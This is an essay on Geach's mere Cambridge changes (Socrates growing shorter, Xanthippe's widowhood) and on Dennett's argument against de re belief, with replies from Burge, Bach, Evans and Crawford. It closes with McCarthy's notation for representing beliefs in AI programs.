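When Ralph first suspects the man in the brown hat, Ralph acquires a suspicion and the man, Ortcutt, becomes someone Ralph suspects. But a doctor who examined Ortcutt before and after would find no difference in him. Peter Geach called a change like Ortcutt's a mere Cambridge change, and Dennett later used the idea in his case against de re belief.

Geach began with a simple definition of change. A thing undergoes a Cambridge change whenever some predicate is true of it at one time and not at another:

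x undergoes a Cambridge change between t₁ and t₂ if and only if there is a predicate F such that "F(x)" is true at one of these times and false at the other.

A predicate, such as "is bald" or "is shorter than Theaetetus", is what remains of a sentence when we take out a name. The definition of Cambridge change doesn't limit which predicates count.

Geach introduced the name in *God and the Soul* (1969) and explained it again in a passage of *Logic Matters* that Paul (2014) transcribes in *'Cambridge' changes*. According to Geach, major works by Cambridge philosophers of the early twentieth century, including Bertrand Russell's *Principles of Mathematics* and J. M. E. McTaggart's *The Nature of Existence*, treated change as simply a matter of one individual's having contradictory attributes at different times. Geach met this tradition early. His father, who had studied under Russell at Trinity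 College, taught him philosophy at home, and the British Academy's memoir of Geach records that he had read a book by McTaggart by the age of thirteen.

### Socrates, the butter and Herbert

Everything we would ordinarily call a change is a Cambridge change. If Socrates puts on weight, "weighs more than 80 kilos" may be false of him in spring and true in autumn. A thing that really changes is some way at one time and not that way at another, and a predicate describing that way is the F that the definition requires. We may have no word for it, as when a leaf turns from one unnamed shade to another. *Mere Cambridge Properties* (Francescotti 1999) avoids this difficulty by stating the definition in terms of properties.

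Not every Cambridge change is a real change. At the beginning of the year, Socrates is taller than the boy Theaetetus, but by the end Theaetetus has outgrown him. "Is shorter than Theaetetus" has become true of Socrates, though his height has not changed. When the price of butter goes up, "costs more than it did last week" becomes true of a block of butter sitting in a larder. When Edith comes to envy Herbert, "is envied by Edith" becomes true of him. Geach held that in one sense of "change", which he admitted is hard to explain, Socrates, the butter and Herbert have not changed at all. They have undergone mere Cambridge changes.

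Such changes are common. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Change and Inconsistency*, a boy becomes a brother when his mother gives birth to a second son. When a couple have their fifth child, the number five becomes the number of their children. Duncombe points out in *Relative Change* that if Theaetetus steps to his left, he changes his distance from everybody else in the world and moves a mountain relative to himself.

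The example of Socrates comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*, where he uses it to set a puzzle. He gets Theaetetus to agree that nothing becomes larger or smaller while it remains equal to itself, and that a thing remains equal to itself if nothing is added or taken away. They also agree that a thing cannot later be what it was not before without a process of becoming. This last principle, which is close to the Cambridge definition, causes the puzzle. Socrates is now smaller than Theaetetus and was not before, so he must have become smaller, but he has lost none of his size. Geach's distinction solves the puzzle by letting us reject that principle, because "smaller than Theaetetus" can become true of Socrates without any process going on in him.

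Geach thought it was a mistake to deny that "is shorter than Theaetetus" is a predicate of Socrates and to treat the sentence as reporting only a relation between two men. If the sentence predicated nothing of either man, and only affirmed a relation between them, we could not understand how its truth might depend on a reality in one of them rather than in the other. But it became true because Theaetetus grew.

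### Real change and intrinsic properties

Most philosophers now explain the difference using intrinsic properties. Broackes (1996), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties*, defines an intrinsic property as one whose possession by an object at a time involves nothing but that object and its parts at that time. Being red and being round are intrinsic properties of a ball, while being in Rhode Island and having once belonged to somebody's sister are extrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* reports something of a consensus that a thing really changes if and only if it gains or loses an intrinsic property. This criterion gives the right answer about Socrates, whose height stays the same, and about the butter.

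It is harder to say exactly which properties are intrinsic. Some of them involve relations, as being square involves a relation among four sides. Broackes suggests excluding only relations to things that are not parts of the object, but this leaves some awkward cases. A key's power to open a certain kind of lock seems to involve locks, though the key would still have that power if it were alone in the world. Size is even harder to classify. Suppose everything in the universe except one ball doubled in size. Some philosophers would say that this is the same as the ball's shrinking to half its size. If they are right, even size is a relation to other things.

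Movement is also hard to classify as real or Cambridge change. If someone slides a cup of coffee across a table, we would normally say that something has happened to the coffee, but the change is in its position relative to other things. Carol Cleland, whose view Francescotti discusses, appeals to Newton's thought experiment in which two globes joined by a string revolve around their common centre. Their distance from each other stays the same, but the tension in the string shows that they are really moving. Cleland concludes that real motion requires an active tendency in the object to be elsewhere, and she extends the idea to change in general. When she outgrew her mother, for example, only she was passing from one height to another.

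This suggests that a mere Cambridge change makes no causal difference, but Francescotti has a good counterexample. Jack is half a mile east of a burning barn. That seems a clear case of a mere Cambridge property, since Jack can acquire it when the fire starts without being affected in any way. But a pilot flying overhead sees Jack and the barn and comes to believe that Jack is half a mile east of the fire. Jack's position relative to the barn has helped cause her belief. The causal test also doesn't apply to the number five, which presumably doesn't cause anything.

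Francescotti's own proposal counts a change as real even if it is only partly internal. Theaetetus really changes when he becomes taller than Socrates by growing, because growing is internal to him, although the result also depends on Socrates's height. A property of a thing is merely Cambridge only if the thing's having it does not consist, even in part, in its having an internal property. The same predicate can therefore mark a real change on one occasion and a mere Cambridge change on another, depending on how it came to be true. Socrates undergoes a mere Cambridge change if he becomes shorter than Theaetetus only because Theaetetus grows, but he really changes if he becomes shorter by shrinking.

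### Xanthippe's widowhood

The moment Socrates died, his wife, Xanthippe, became a widow, wherever she was and whether or not she knew it. Philosophers who agree that her becoming a widow was a mere Cambridge change in her still disagree about whether it was an event.

For the American philosopher Jaegwon Kim, an event is an object's having a property at a time. Writing [(x, t), P] for the event of x's having P at t, he gives this condition for identity:

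[(x, t), P] = [(y, t′), Q] if and only if x = y, t = t′ and P = Q.

Socrates' death and Xanthippe's becoming a widow happen at the same time, but Kim counts them as two events because they involve different people and different properties. He does so even though, necessarily, Xanthippe's husband dies at a given moment if and only if she becomes a widow at that moment. He also denies that the death caused the widowhood, because the widowhood began immediately and would have done so however far apart the couple were. In *Noncausal connections* (1993), first published in 1974, he argues that noncausal dependence between events is common.

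Kim's theory produces a great many events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002), it counts Caesar's death and his violent death as two events, because dying and dying violently are different properties. The American philosopher David Lewis raises a worry about this in *Events*. On his account, one event depends causally on another, distinct event if it would not have occurred without it. Xanthippe would not have become a widow that day if Socrates had not died. If these are two distinct events, Lewis's account makes the dependence causal, and he thought a theory with this sort of result has too many events.

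Ullin Place, a British philosopher, accepted the result. He held that a husband's death causes his widow to acquire a new legal and social status. The essay *Is the death of Socrates the cause of Xanthippe’s becoming a widow* replies that the death and the becoming a widow are one event described in two ways, just as the monarch's tap on a man's shoulder is also his ennoblement. It argues that the dependence runs in both directions, because Socrates would not have died when he did if Xanthippe had not become a widow when she did.

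An obvious objection is that Xanthippe could then have saved Socrates' life by divorcing him. The essay answers that a divorce would only have prevented him from dying as her husband, since the hemlock would have killed him anyway. That is surely right, but it undermines the claim that the dependence runs both ways, because Socrates could have died when he did without leaving a widow. One can still hold that there was a single event if "Xanthippe's becoming a widow" picks out the death by a feature it might have lacked, as "the worst storm of the year" picks out a storm.

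Paul Helm, replying to Kim in 1975, denied that mere Cambridge changes are events. The Theopolis Institute's *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008) quotes two of his arguments for this. In one, a man whose father died long ago has a child, which makes his father a grandfather. Events happen to things, and the father no longer exists, so his becoming a grandfather cannot be an event. But Xanthippe was alive when she became a widow, so Kim could agree about the dead father without giving up his view of her.

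Helm's other argument is that a logical consequence of an event is not another event. Given that Xanthippe was married to Socrates, her becoming a widow follows logically from his death. Kim agrees that the two are necessarily connected but does not think this shows that there is only one event, so Helm has to rely on the claim that nothing further happened to Xanthippe.

The Theopolis Institute finds this hard to believe, because Xanthippe would probably have named becoming a widow as the most significant event of her year. But she might have been thinking of the grief and the loss of support, which were real changes in her life. If she had lived apart from Socrates and never heard of his death, she would still have become a widow, and the year might have seemed uneventful to her.

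The disagreement between Kim and Helm is partly about the word "event". Some philosophers, such as Lawrence Lombard, hold that an event must involve something like movement from one quality to another, so Xanthippe's becoming a widow is not an event. Others allow events in which nothing changes, such as a rest under a tree. Kim and Helm could agree on every fact about what went on in the prison and at Xanthippe's house and still disagree about how many events there were.

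### Money, wars and works of art

David Weberman (1999) makes a more substantial objection in *Cambridge changes revisited*, where he argues that some relational changes are real changes. He says we identify some things, such as social phenomena, historical events and works of art, by properties that we cannot reduce to physical ones. On his view, such a thing really changes when it gains or loses a relational property that bears on how we identify it and distinguish it from other things.

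Whether a change is a mere Cambridge change plausibly depends on what we are interested in. When a government withdraws a banknote, the paper and ink stay the same, but the note is no longer money. This is a mere Cambridge change in the piece of paper, but a very important one if we are interested in the currency. Even a past event can undergo a Cambridge change. The assassination at Sarajevo in June 1914 became the beginning of a world war only when the armies marched later that summer. The shooting itself could no longer be altered, but a historian who asks what began the war identifies the shooting partly by what came later.

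Weberman's criterion faces a difficulty if being money is part of what makes the note the thing it is. The withdrawal may then destroy one thing, the money, and leave another, the paper, as it was. A change requires something that exists both before and after it, so Weberman needs properties that matter to what a thing is but that the thing can survive losing. A painting that critics come to see as the first of a new movement may be a better example, since it remains the same painting but acquires a place in the history of art.

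The Theopolis Institute applies the criterion to Xanthippe and concludes, less convincingly, that she really changed. People might well have identified her as Socrates' wife, but she was the same woman before she met him and after he died. Weberman's argument is stronger for her position in Athenian society, which did change when he died, than for Xanthippe herself. The butter is also unaffected, because we can identify a block of butter without knowing what it costs.

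### Becoming an object of envy

Suppose that Herbert has owned a house by the sea for ten years, and Edith hears about it at a party and begins to envy him. Edith has really changed. She is irritable for the rest of the evening and lies awake comparing her flat with his house. Herbert has been asleep the whole time. The philosopher George Schlesinger suggested that a mere Cambridge property of a thing cannot be detected anywhere in the region the thing occupies. An observer who could perfectly examine every part of Herbert, but nothing outside him, could not discover that Edith had begun to envy him.

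If her envy makes her rude to Herbert at work the next day and he is hurt, that is a real change in him, but it required her rudeness, and she might have kept her feelings to herself. Fame is a more difficult case because someone can become famous entirely through changes in other people. Weberman could say that a celebrity, as a social figure, really changes when the public loses interest. But one person's private envy does not give Herbert a new social position.

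It is less clear that Edith's envy is entirely internal to her. Broackes observes that if Jane could not think of Bertrand Russell unless he existed, then thinking of Russell is extrinsic to Jane. Francescotti considers someone who moves to Twin Earth and, according to externalists, no longer has thoughts about water, although nothing inside her has changed. He counts having a thought about water as a genuine property of hers because it is partly internal, but losing it this way as a mere Cambridge change.

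The thing thought about may be asleep or on the other side of the world, or it may no longer exist. In another of Geach's examples, a schoolboy comes to admire Socrates, who thereby gains an admirer more than two thousand years after his death.

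## Spies, Cambridge change and the argument against de re belief

When a schoolboy comes to admire Socrates, only the boy changes. Dennett's argument against de re belief relies on cases in which nothing happens to the believer. Somebody else joins a spy ring or moves house, and a speaker can then truly say that the believer has a belief about a different person. Dennett thinks that if the believer has stayed exactly the same, a psychologist has nothing new to record.

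### The recruit

Dennett's 1980 draft includes the example "The shortest spy is a woman." In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"*, McCarthy asked whether this sentence expresses a belief about the shortest spy, whoever that may be.

Vera, who is 150 cm tall, is the shortest spy. Ralph has never heard of her, but he believes on general grounds that the shortest spy is a woman. At noon on Tuesday, an intelligence service recruits Otto, who is 148 cm tall. Ralph is mowing his lawn at the time and notices nothing.

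| | Before noon | After noon |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest spy | Vera, 150 cm | Otto, 148 cm |
| "The shortest spy is a woman" | true | false |
| What Ralph would say, bet or do | no difference | no difference |

On the latitudinarian view, Ralph believed of Vera until noon that she was a woman, and after noon he believed this of Otto. A doctor who examined Ralph just before and just after noon would find nothing to explain the change.

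In another of Dennett's examples, Herb thinks that California should deport every Iranian who lives there. Sam is an Iranian living in California, but Herb has never met him. McCarthy said only that the case raises good questions. One is when Herb's belief came to be about Sam. If Sam moved from Nevada last week, the belief came to be about him as he drove across the state line, perhaps while Herb was asleep.

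With Geach's notion of a mere Cambridge change, we can set out the argument in steps:

1. Which real thing a belief concerns can change while the believer stays exactly as she was.
2. When that happens, her coming to have a belief about the new thing is a mere Cambridge change in her.
3. Whatever explains what she does must make a difference in her.
4. So her relation to the real thing does not explain what she does.
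5. Two beliefs belong to different psychological kinds only if the difference between them helps to explain what people do.
6. So a belief does not belong to a separate psychological kind because it relates the believer to a real thing.

The conclusion still allows that people have beliefs about real things and that many de re reports are true. A lottery ticket becomes the winning ticket when somebody draws its number in another city. It really is the winning ticket, but winning tickets are not a kind of paper. In the same way, a belief can be about a real thing without de re beliefs being a distinct kind of belief.

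### The man in the fog

Ralph's only connection with Vera is that she fits a description, and many beliefs are not like that. Tyler Burge, in "Belief De Re" (1977), considers seeing a man come towards you through a swirling fog and believing that he is wearing a red cap. You may not see him well enough to give a description that fits only him. "The man I am now looking at" would fit only him, but Burge sees no reason to think that people always have such a description in mind. A small child can see a man in the fog without yet having the idea of seeing. Seeing the man connects the viewer with him, whether or not she has any thought about seeing.

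This is a good objection to the view that every belief picks out its object by description, but it is weaker against step 1. Suppose that while the viewer blinks, the man steps behind a tree and another man in a red cap takes his place. She goes on thinking "He has a red cap" and is now thinking it about somebody else, though she has noticed no change.

Burge himself accepts something very like this. *De Re and De Dicto Explanation of Action* (Crawford 2012) discusses an example from Burge's later work in which Alfred sees an apple on the counter, takes it to be wholesome and eats it. Alfred might instead have seen a different apple that looked just the same but was rotten inside. Burge comments that "The nature of his mental state is the same" in both situations, and that only Alfred's relation to his surroundings differs.

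Burge also makes the more ambitious claim that de re belief is more basic than de dicto belief. Suppose someone has learned to produce sentences about spies and their heights by following rules, but has never connected any word with anything she has seen or handled. Burge would deny that she understands the sentences. If he is right, nobody could have beliefs like Ralph's about the shortest spy without also having some beliefs that are about particular things because of direct contact with them.

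Dennett could grant that an agent may well need dealings with some real things before it has a notional world. But it doesn't follow that Alfred's belief would have been of a different kind if a different apple had been on the counter. Similarly, every loaf is baked in some oven, but bakers don't classify loaves by oven.

### Perception, memory and the past

A defender of de re belief can also say that the story about the recruit is an argument against a view that few people hold. The blog post *De re Belief* (2007) says that for Jones to believe, of the tallest spy, that he is a spy, the spy must exist and Jones must have some kind of causal acquaintance with him. Ralph has no such acquaintance with Vera or Otto. On this account he never had a de re belief about either, so his de re beliefs did not change at noon on Tuesday.

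Kent Bach developed a view of this sort in "De re belief and methodological solipsism", which appeared alongside "Beyond Belief" in *Thought and object essays on intentionality* (Woodfield, 1982). For Bach, the object of a de re belief is whatever stands in the right relation to the believer's thought, and it need not fit any description she could give. She may be perceiving the thing, remembering it, or thinking of it because others have told her about it. A perception works rather like the word "that", since the same inner state can pick out different things in different surroundings.

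Bach's links are a reason to doubt step 2. When Ralph first saw the man in the brown hat, light reached Ralph's eyes and he became suspicious. That was a real change in Ralph, and by Francescotti's criterion a change that is even partly internal is not a mere Cambridge change. People usually acquire de re beliefs by looking and listening, which they cannot do without changing.

They make more trouble for step 1. Ralph's memory of the man at the beach comes from Ortcutt, and that stays true if Ortcutt emigrates, dyes his hair or dies. Nothing anyone does on Tuesday can turn it into a memory of another man, because nobody can change what happened at the beach. So a memory cannot switch from one person to another, unlike a belief about "the shortest spy", which can do so without the believer noticing.

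To deal with memory, Dennett has to compare two possible believers instead of one believer at two times. Suppose Ortcutt has an identical twin, and the brothers tossed a coin to decide which of them would go to the beach. If the coin had landed the other way, Ralph would be just as he is now, but he would be remembering the twin. Step 1 then becomes:

1′. Two believers who are exactly alike inside may have beliefs that concern different real things.

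The revised argument still works, but it no longer relies much on Cambridge change. It is now the Twin Earth argument with people in place of water. Anyone who already thinks that the Earthling and her twin differ psychologically will say the same about Ralph and the man he would have been. The recruit is still a good example of how weakly a description alone can connect a person with a thing, but it cannot support a general case against de re belief.

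Bach's account also suggests that there may be an inner difference after all. At Disneyland, Brenda would change her mind about Bill if she saw him burst into tears, and Sally, who had only reasoned about him, would not. If Bill were replaced with a perfect hologram, Brenda would go on watching it and revising her opinion in the same way, though she would no longer be related to any person. So thinking that tracks its object through the senses does seem to be a psychological kind, and Sally's belief doesn't belong to it. But a belief can belong to this kind without having a real object, so the kind is not the same as de re belief as philosophers define it.

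Dennett says something similar near the end of "Beyond Belief", in a passage that McCarthy copied into his notes on *Dennett's "The intentional stance"*. Dennett finds a "grain of truth" in Russell's view that a believer stands in a special relation to some of "the things he thinks with". He wants to study this relation as part of the psychology of notional worlds, where he expects to find distinctions that cut across the ones philosophers have drawn. Suppose, for example, that a detective has spent two years investigating an unknown burglar. She knows his shoe size, his taste in silver and the nights he prefers, and he is as vivid to her as her colleagues are. If three men actually committed the burglaries, there may be nobody her beliefs are about. Her thinking is still much more like thinking about someone she knows than like Ralph's idle opinion about the shortest spy.

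### Knowing which thing one is thinking about

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher whose book *The Varieties of Reference* also came out in 1982, wanted a more demanding relation than Bach's. He began from a principle he found in Russell, that nobody can make a judgement about a thing without knowing which thing it is. Suppose a man once briefly watched two indistinguishable steel balls hanging from the same point and rotating about it, and now believes nothing about one that he does not also believe about the other. Evans thought it natural to say that this man cannot think about just one of them, because he cannot distinguish it from the other.

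Evans thinks that some thoughts also depend on their objects for their existence. Crawford illustrates the dispute about such thoughts with an example adapted from Christopher Peacocke. Roxanne sees a container in front of her, believes that it holds the pills she needs to live, and reaches for it. Her twin reaches out in just the same way but is hallucinating. Evans would say that Roxanne has a thought about that container, while her twin only seems to herself to have one. If he is right, step 6 is false, because whether someone has a certain thought can depend on whether a real object is present.

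The philosophers Harold Noonan, Gabriel Segal and Peter Carruthers replied that such thoughts are redundant. Both women reach out for the same reasons, and both are equally sensible in doing so. Whatever we say about the twin's state of mind to explain why she reached also explains why Roxanne did. Dennett could say that both notional worlds include a container of pills within arm's reach, and that in one case a real container matches it.

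This seems right about a single reach, but keeping track of something over time is harder to describe without mentioning the thing. A conjuror puts a coin under one of three identical cups and slides them around. Ada follows the cup with the coin. Ben has looked away and knows only that the coin is under one of them. After twenty moves, Ada confidently points to a cup, and Ben guesses. Her eyes and head moved differently each time, and it is hard to say what those movements had in common except that they kept her attention on that cup.

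Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, holds that explanations by belief and desire are justified because they unite varied behaviour in this way. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, and does nothing else to get food, the chemical explains all its food-seeking. But another animal may dig, climb or lie in wait, prompted by many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all this behaviour, but its movements are alike in tending to bring it food. Someone might argue in the same way that we need the actual cup to unify what Ada does.

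The conjuror can test that by secretly exchanging the cup for another while his sleeve covers both. Ada will follow the replacement just as carefully. The cup she *takes* to hold the coin unites her movements before and after the exchange, and that cup belongs to her notional world. Bennett's own account is compatible with this. He groups an animal's behaviour by whether its surroundings resemble ones where food is available, since an animal may snap at bark that looks like a fly. On that account, we have to mention flies to explain the snapping, but not any particular fly.

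A person also probably doesn't always need to know which thing she is thinking about. McCarthy imagines Tom, who has learned to recognise the features of mammals and hears that dugongs are mammals. He knows nothing else about dugongs and couldn't pick one out at a zoo. But if someone shows him a dugong, he will look for mammalian features, and he won't search for dugong eggs. He might accept a job milking dugongs. McCarthy concludes, sensibly, that Tom knows something about dugongs. Evans could fairly point out that the example concerns a kind of animal and not an individual, but it is easy to adapt. Someone who learns only that her new neighbour is called Maurice and is allergic to nuts can bake him a cake without nuts.

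### Must the explanation lie inside the agent?

According to step 3, whatever explains an agent's behaviour must make a difference in the agent. It is surprising that Dennett, in particular, relies on this. Stich (2011) stresses in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that when Dennett attributes beliefs to a system, he makes no claim about how it works inside, except that its mechanism produces the behaviour he predicts. Dennett describes a woman, Mary, and two robots that behave as she does. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely model Mary's. The other, Sally, responds to everything as Ruth does but computes its responses differently. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. So differences inside a system can be irrelevant to what it believes, and it's fair to ask why Dennett should care that there is no difference inside Ralph.

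He can answer by talking about dispositions instead of mechanisms:

3′. Whatever explains what an agent does must make a difference to what the agent is disposed to do.

Mary and Sally are made differently but would do the same things, so a psychologist who uses the intentional stance can ignore the difference. Ralph, too, would do the same things after noon as before. The revised step makes no claim about how beliefs look in the brain, but it does assume that Ralph's dispositions depend only on his own state, so they cannot change just because a stranger has joined the secret service. That is very plausible if a disposition concerns what he would do in each of a range of situations, and those situations are described the same way before and after noon.

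Bennett agrees with Dennett that an animal's relations to its surroundings help determine what it believes, and are not merely evidence of it. This conflicts with step 3 less than it may seem to, because many of the relations he mentions concern how the animal *would* move in various environments, and an animal keeps these dispositions wherever it goes.

Dennett's views about evolution are harder to fit in. He came to hold that we can identify an animal's beliefs only by making assumptions about what natural selection designed its parts to do. Bennett wonders how people explained one another before anyone had thought of natural selection. Dennett's example in *The Intentional Stance* is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. It enters a certain inner state whenever it detects a quarter, but it cannot distinguish quarters from a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In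 New York, the machine makes a mistake if it accepts the Panamanian coin. If its owners move it to Panama for use with the local coins, entering the same state in response to that coin is no longer a mistake. The machine's new job has changed what the state is about, which is a mere Cambridge change in the machine.

Dennett evidently doesn't deny that the content of a state can change in this way. He has to deny that such a change explains the machine's next move, since the machine would have delivered a can of lemonade in either country. The two claims are consistent, but together they imply that the part of content that depends on a thing's history or owners doesn't help predict what the thing will do next. That part may still explain other facts. For example, the machine is in a Panamanian bus station because it accepts Panamanian coins.

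### Trying and succeeding

Many philosophers have thought it obvious that a person's attitudes towards an object partly explain what she does to it. In *De re belief in action* (1982), Lynne Rudder Baker argued that the usual accounts of how this works face serious difficulties and that patching them will not help. Philosophers often discuss her article as a contribution to the theory of de re belief, but she agrees with Dennett on this point. Crawford lists both of them among the philosophers who deny that de re reports explain action.

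Baker's example is Macbeth, who seems to see a dagger in the air, reaches for it and closes his hand on nothing. If a real dagger had been there, she says, he would have seized it with the same attitudes and the same movements. The attitudes explain why he reached and grasped. To explain why he would have ended up holding a dagger, we only have to add that there was one where his hand closed.

Crawford replies that we need to explain both what the agent is trying to do and what the agent actually does. He agrees with nearly everyone that de dicto reports explain attempts. Oedipus has solved the riddle of the Sphinx, and he marries Jocasta because he believes that this is how to accept the Thebans' thanks. This belief shows why the marriage was reasonable from his point of view. But we may also want to know how he came to marry his mother. His reasons can't explain that, since he had every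 reason to avoid it. Crawford explains it by saying that Oedipus believed, *of his mother*, that marrying her would please the Thebans.

Crawford illustrates the difference between the two explanations with a story about a party. Ralph never misses a chance to shake hands with a pillar of the community and would never knowingly shake hands with a spy. He recognises Ortcutt as the respectable man from the beach, goes over and shakes his hand, but Ortcutt is a spy. We can explain Ralph's attempt to shake the hand of a pillar of the community from his point of view. To explain why he shook a spy's hand, Crawford says, we have to add that there was a spy whom he believed to be a pillar of the community.

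He makes the same point about prediction. Suppose Ortcutt is at the bar with the mayor, who really is a pillar of the community, and Ralph approaches with his hand out. Even if we know that Ralph wants to shake a pillar's hand, we can't predict whose hand he will shake. He will shake Ortcutt's if he takes Ortcutt for the pillar, but the mayor's if he believes that Ortcutt is the pillar and mistakes the mayor for Ortcutt. In the second case, Ralph's two mistakes cancel out and he gets what he wanted.

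This is the best argument for using de re reports to explain action, and it shows that step 3 is ambiguous. "What she does" may mean what an agent attempts or what she brings about. Two agents who are exactly alike will attempt the same things, but one may end up holding a dagger while the other holds nothing. Success depends on the real object, as a ticket-holder's sudden wealth depends on a draw in another city. If psychology has to explain success as well as attempts, it cannot leave out real objects.

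Dennett can accept all this and still deny that it requires a special kind of belief. We can predict the handshake if we know how things look to Ralph and who is standing where. Ralph takes the man on the left for the pillar of the community he saw at the beach, and the man on the left is the mayor. A de re report combines both facts in one sentence, which is convenient when we don't have time to describe the room.

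The report by itself is also less informative than the party makes it seem. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a pillar of the community, but he also believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, because of the brown hat. We would expect Ralph to shake Ortcutt's hand given the first report, but to refuse given the second. Both reports are true, and Crawford emphasises that de re reports can attribute conflicting beliefs to a rational person. We only know what Ralph will do once we know that Ortcutt has come without his hat, and so looks to Ralph like the man from the beach.

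Crawford has a further objection to dividing an action into an inner part and a fact about the surroundings. Oedipus intentionally kisses Jocasta. Suppose we divide this into his intentionally puckering his lips and Jocasta's being in front of them. Jocasta is his mother, so his mother was in front of them too, but he did not intentionally kiss his mother. The division leaves out what made the kiss intentional as a kiss for Jocasta. This is a problem for philosophers who offer the division as a complete account of why an intentional action was reasonable. Dennett has an easier answer, since he can explain why the kiss was reasonable by referring to Oedipus's notional Jocasta, who is his wife and not his mother. The match between that notional woman and the real one explains whom he kissed.

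Crawford also rewrites Macbeth's scene to test Baker's account. Macbeth is still hallucinating, but this time a real dagger, which he cannot see, happens to hang exactly where he seems to see one. He clutches at the hallucinated dagger and grasps the real one. His attitudes and movements are the same as those of a man who sees a dagger and takes it, yet he took this dagger by coincidence, not intentionally. Crawford concludes that clutching the dagger is something Macbeth does, rather than something that happens to him, only if he intends, of that dagger, to clutch it.

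The case shows that Baker's two ingredients are not enough, because a dagger in the right place must also affect where the hand goes. But it isn't clear that this requires a de re intention as a further state of mind. If the real dagger is moved ten centimetres to the left, the man who sees it will adjust his reach, while the man who is hallucinating will grasp at the old spot. The two men are connected with the dagger differently, and we can describe that difference without deciding how many kinds of intention there are. "He intended to take *that* dagger" is a short way of saying that the dagger affected where he reached.

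Connections of this sort matter most when success is regular. Luck can explain one successful grasp, but not a postman who delivers four hundred letters to the right doors every morning. To explain his record, we have to say that the street as he knows it matches the actual street, and that he would notice if somebody renumbered the houses.

### What Dennett keeps

Dennett therefore has good reason to keep using de re reports, which describe how an agent is related to real things. Suppose Herb gets a job deciding who may stay in California, and a friend warns Sam, "The new man thinks you should be deported." The warning is useful because it combines Herb's general opinion with a fact about where Sam lives, and Sam needs to know the result more than he needs to know how Herb thinks. If Sam moves back to Nevada, the warning no longer applies, even though Herb's opinions haven't changed.

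Bennett separates the question of whether statements of the form "x believes that P" are true from the question of whether there are such items as beliefs. He suggests that the statements may be true even if the noun "belief" is misleading. In the same way, "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" may be true even though Ralph's mind contains no special item called a de re belief.

Dennett's argument therefore has less to do with logic than the long discussion of exportation might suggest. In *Relational Belief*, Salmon says that Ralph's beliefs pose no special difficulty when considered apart from the people around him, since he is merely ignorant of a fact. Salmon regards the puzzle about Ortcutt as one for the philosophy of logic. Dennett could agree with Salmon that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy. He would disagree about the singular proposition that Ralph is then supposed to believe,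 but nothing about recruits or twins shows that the formula ∃x Bᵣ Spy(x) is incoherent.

The case for de dicto beliefs as a psychological kind is no stronger. Dennett closes by dismissing "the mythic phenomena of *de re* and *de dicto* beliefs." Crawford does not draw this conclusion, but his account of the two kinds of report suggests why it may be reasonable. A speaker giving a de dicto report temporarily pretends to share the believer's view of what exists, while one giving a de re report keeps to her own view. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" and "Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy" can therefore both report a single suspicion that Ralph formed one evening.

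Dennett would rather ask how to design a creature with the sort of notional world that people typically have, which he calls an "engineering" question. Such a creature would have to be able to keep separate files on a man in a brown hat and a man at the beach, and to combine them if it learned that both men were Ortcutt.

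## How belief reports were formalised for computers

To build a creature with two files on Ortcutt, a designer would have to choose a language for its memory. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted a notation in which a program could store what Ralph or Tom believes and reason about it. He read "Beyond Belief" with that aim, first as a draft in 1980 and then in 1988 as a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*. He complained that Dennett, like all philosophers, spent more time arguing with other philosophers than working on the problems.

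### Propositions for a robot

In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"*, McCarthy doubts that one has to settle what propositions are before using them. He prefers to give them an abstract syntax, which he had developed for programming languages. A sum can be written as "a + b", "+ a b" or "a b +", and a program can work with any of these as long as it can recognise a sum, build one from two numbers and take it apart. An abstract syntax specifies those operations and leaves the notation open. Similarly, a proposition could have parts without being a string of symbols in some inner language, and it could determine a set of possible worlds without being that set. "91 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 5" would then both determine the empty set but still be different propositions, because they have different parts.

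McCarthy also saw no need for a strict rule about when two propositions are the same, and thought such rules led people "into mischief". Treating "The door is not unlocked" and "The door is locked" as the same proposition simplifies a program that only does logic, but a program that reasons about people who are confused by double negatives has to keep them apart. In *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, McCarthy (1979) left both options open and expected that researchers would have to study both. This is close to Stich's view that how alike two beliefs must be to count as the same depends on why somebody is asking.

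In his 1988 notes, *Dennett's "The intentional stance"*, McCarthy mainly complains that Dennett neglects the design stance, or predicting what a thing will do from how it was designed to work. Dennett never discusses how to build a system in which propositions play a causal role. So McCarthy asks whether a robot's propositions could meet Dennett's three demands. The robot can grasp propositions if its memory contains sentences that express them. McCarthy's theory of concepts would distinguish marrying Jocasta from marrying one's mother. The robot's builders can say which of the sentences are true.

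On Twin Earth the robot would wrongly call XYZ water. This doesn't worry McCarthy, because chemistry allows no such liquid, and the robot would achieve its goals with XYZ anyway. He worries more about a robot that breaks down in surroundings that a person would soon adapt to. He proposes storing every fact relative to a context, C₀. While the robot stays where C₀ holds, it treats the facts as simply true. If it meets a contradiction elsewhere, it keeps as many of its beliefs as the new experience allows.

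This is sensible engineering, but anyone who adopts it concedes a good deal to Dennett. The robot has the same sentence in memory on both planets, and the sentence is true on one and false on the other. The sentence has a definite truth value only in a given context, much as "I wrote the *Treatise*" has one only for a given speaker.

### Mike's telephone number

McCarthy's theory of concepts starts from an example. Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and Mary has the same number as Mike. If Pat dialled Mike's number, he dialled Mary's. But he may know Mike's number without knowing Mary's, because he may not know that they share a number.

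Frege would say that the words "Mike's telephone number" refer to the number in the sentence about dialling and to a sense in the sentence about knowing. McCarthy instead gives the program two terms, with a capital letter for a concept and a small letter for the thing:

- mike is the man, and Mike is the concept of him.
- telephone mike is the number, and Telephone Mike is the concept of Mike's number.

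The two facts about Pat and Mary are then:

(1) true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)

(2) true Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike)

In line 1, "Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)" names a proposition, and "true" asserts it. Line 2 asserts that the two concepts are concepts of the same thing. A function called denot leads from a concept to the thing it is a concept of, so that denot Telephone Mike = telephone mike. From line 2 it follows that the numbers themselves are identical:

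(3) telephone mary = telephone mike

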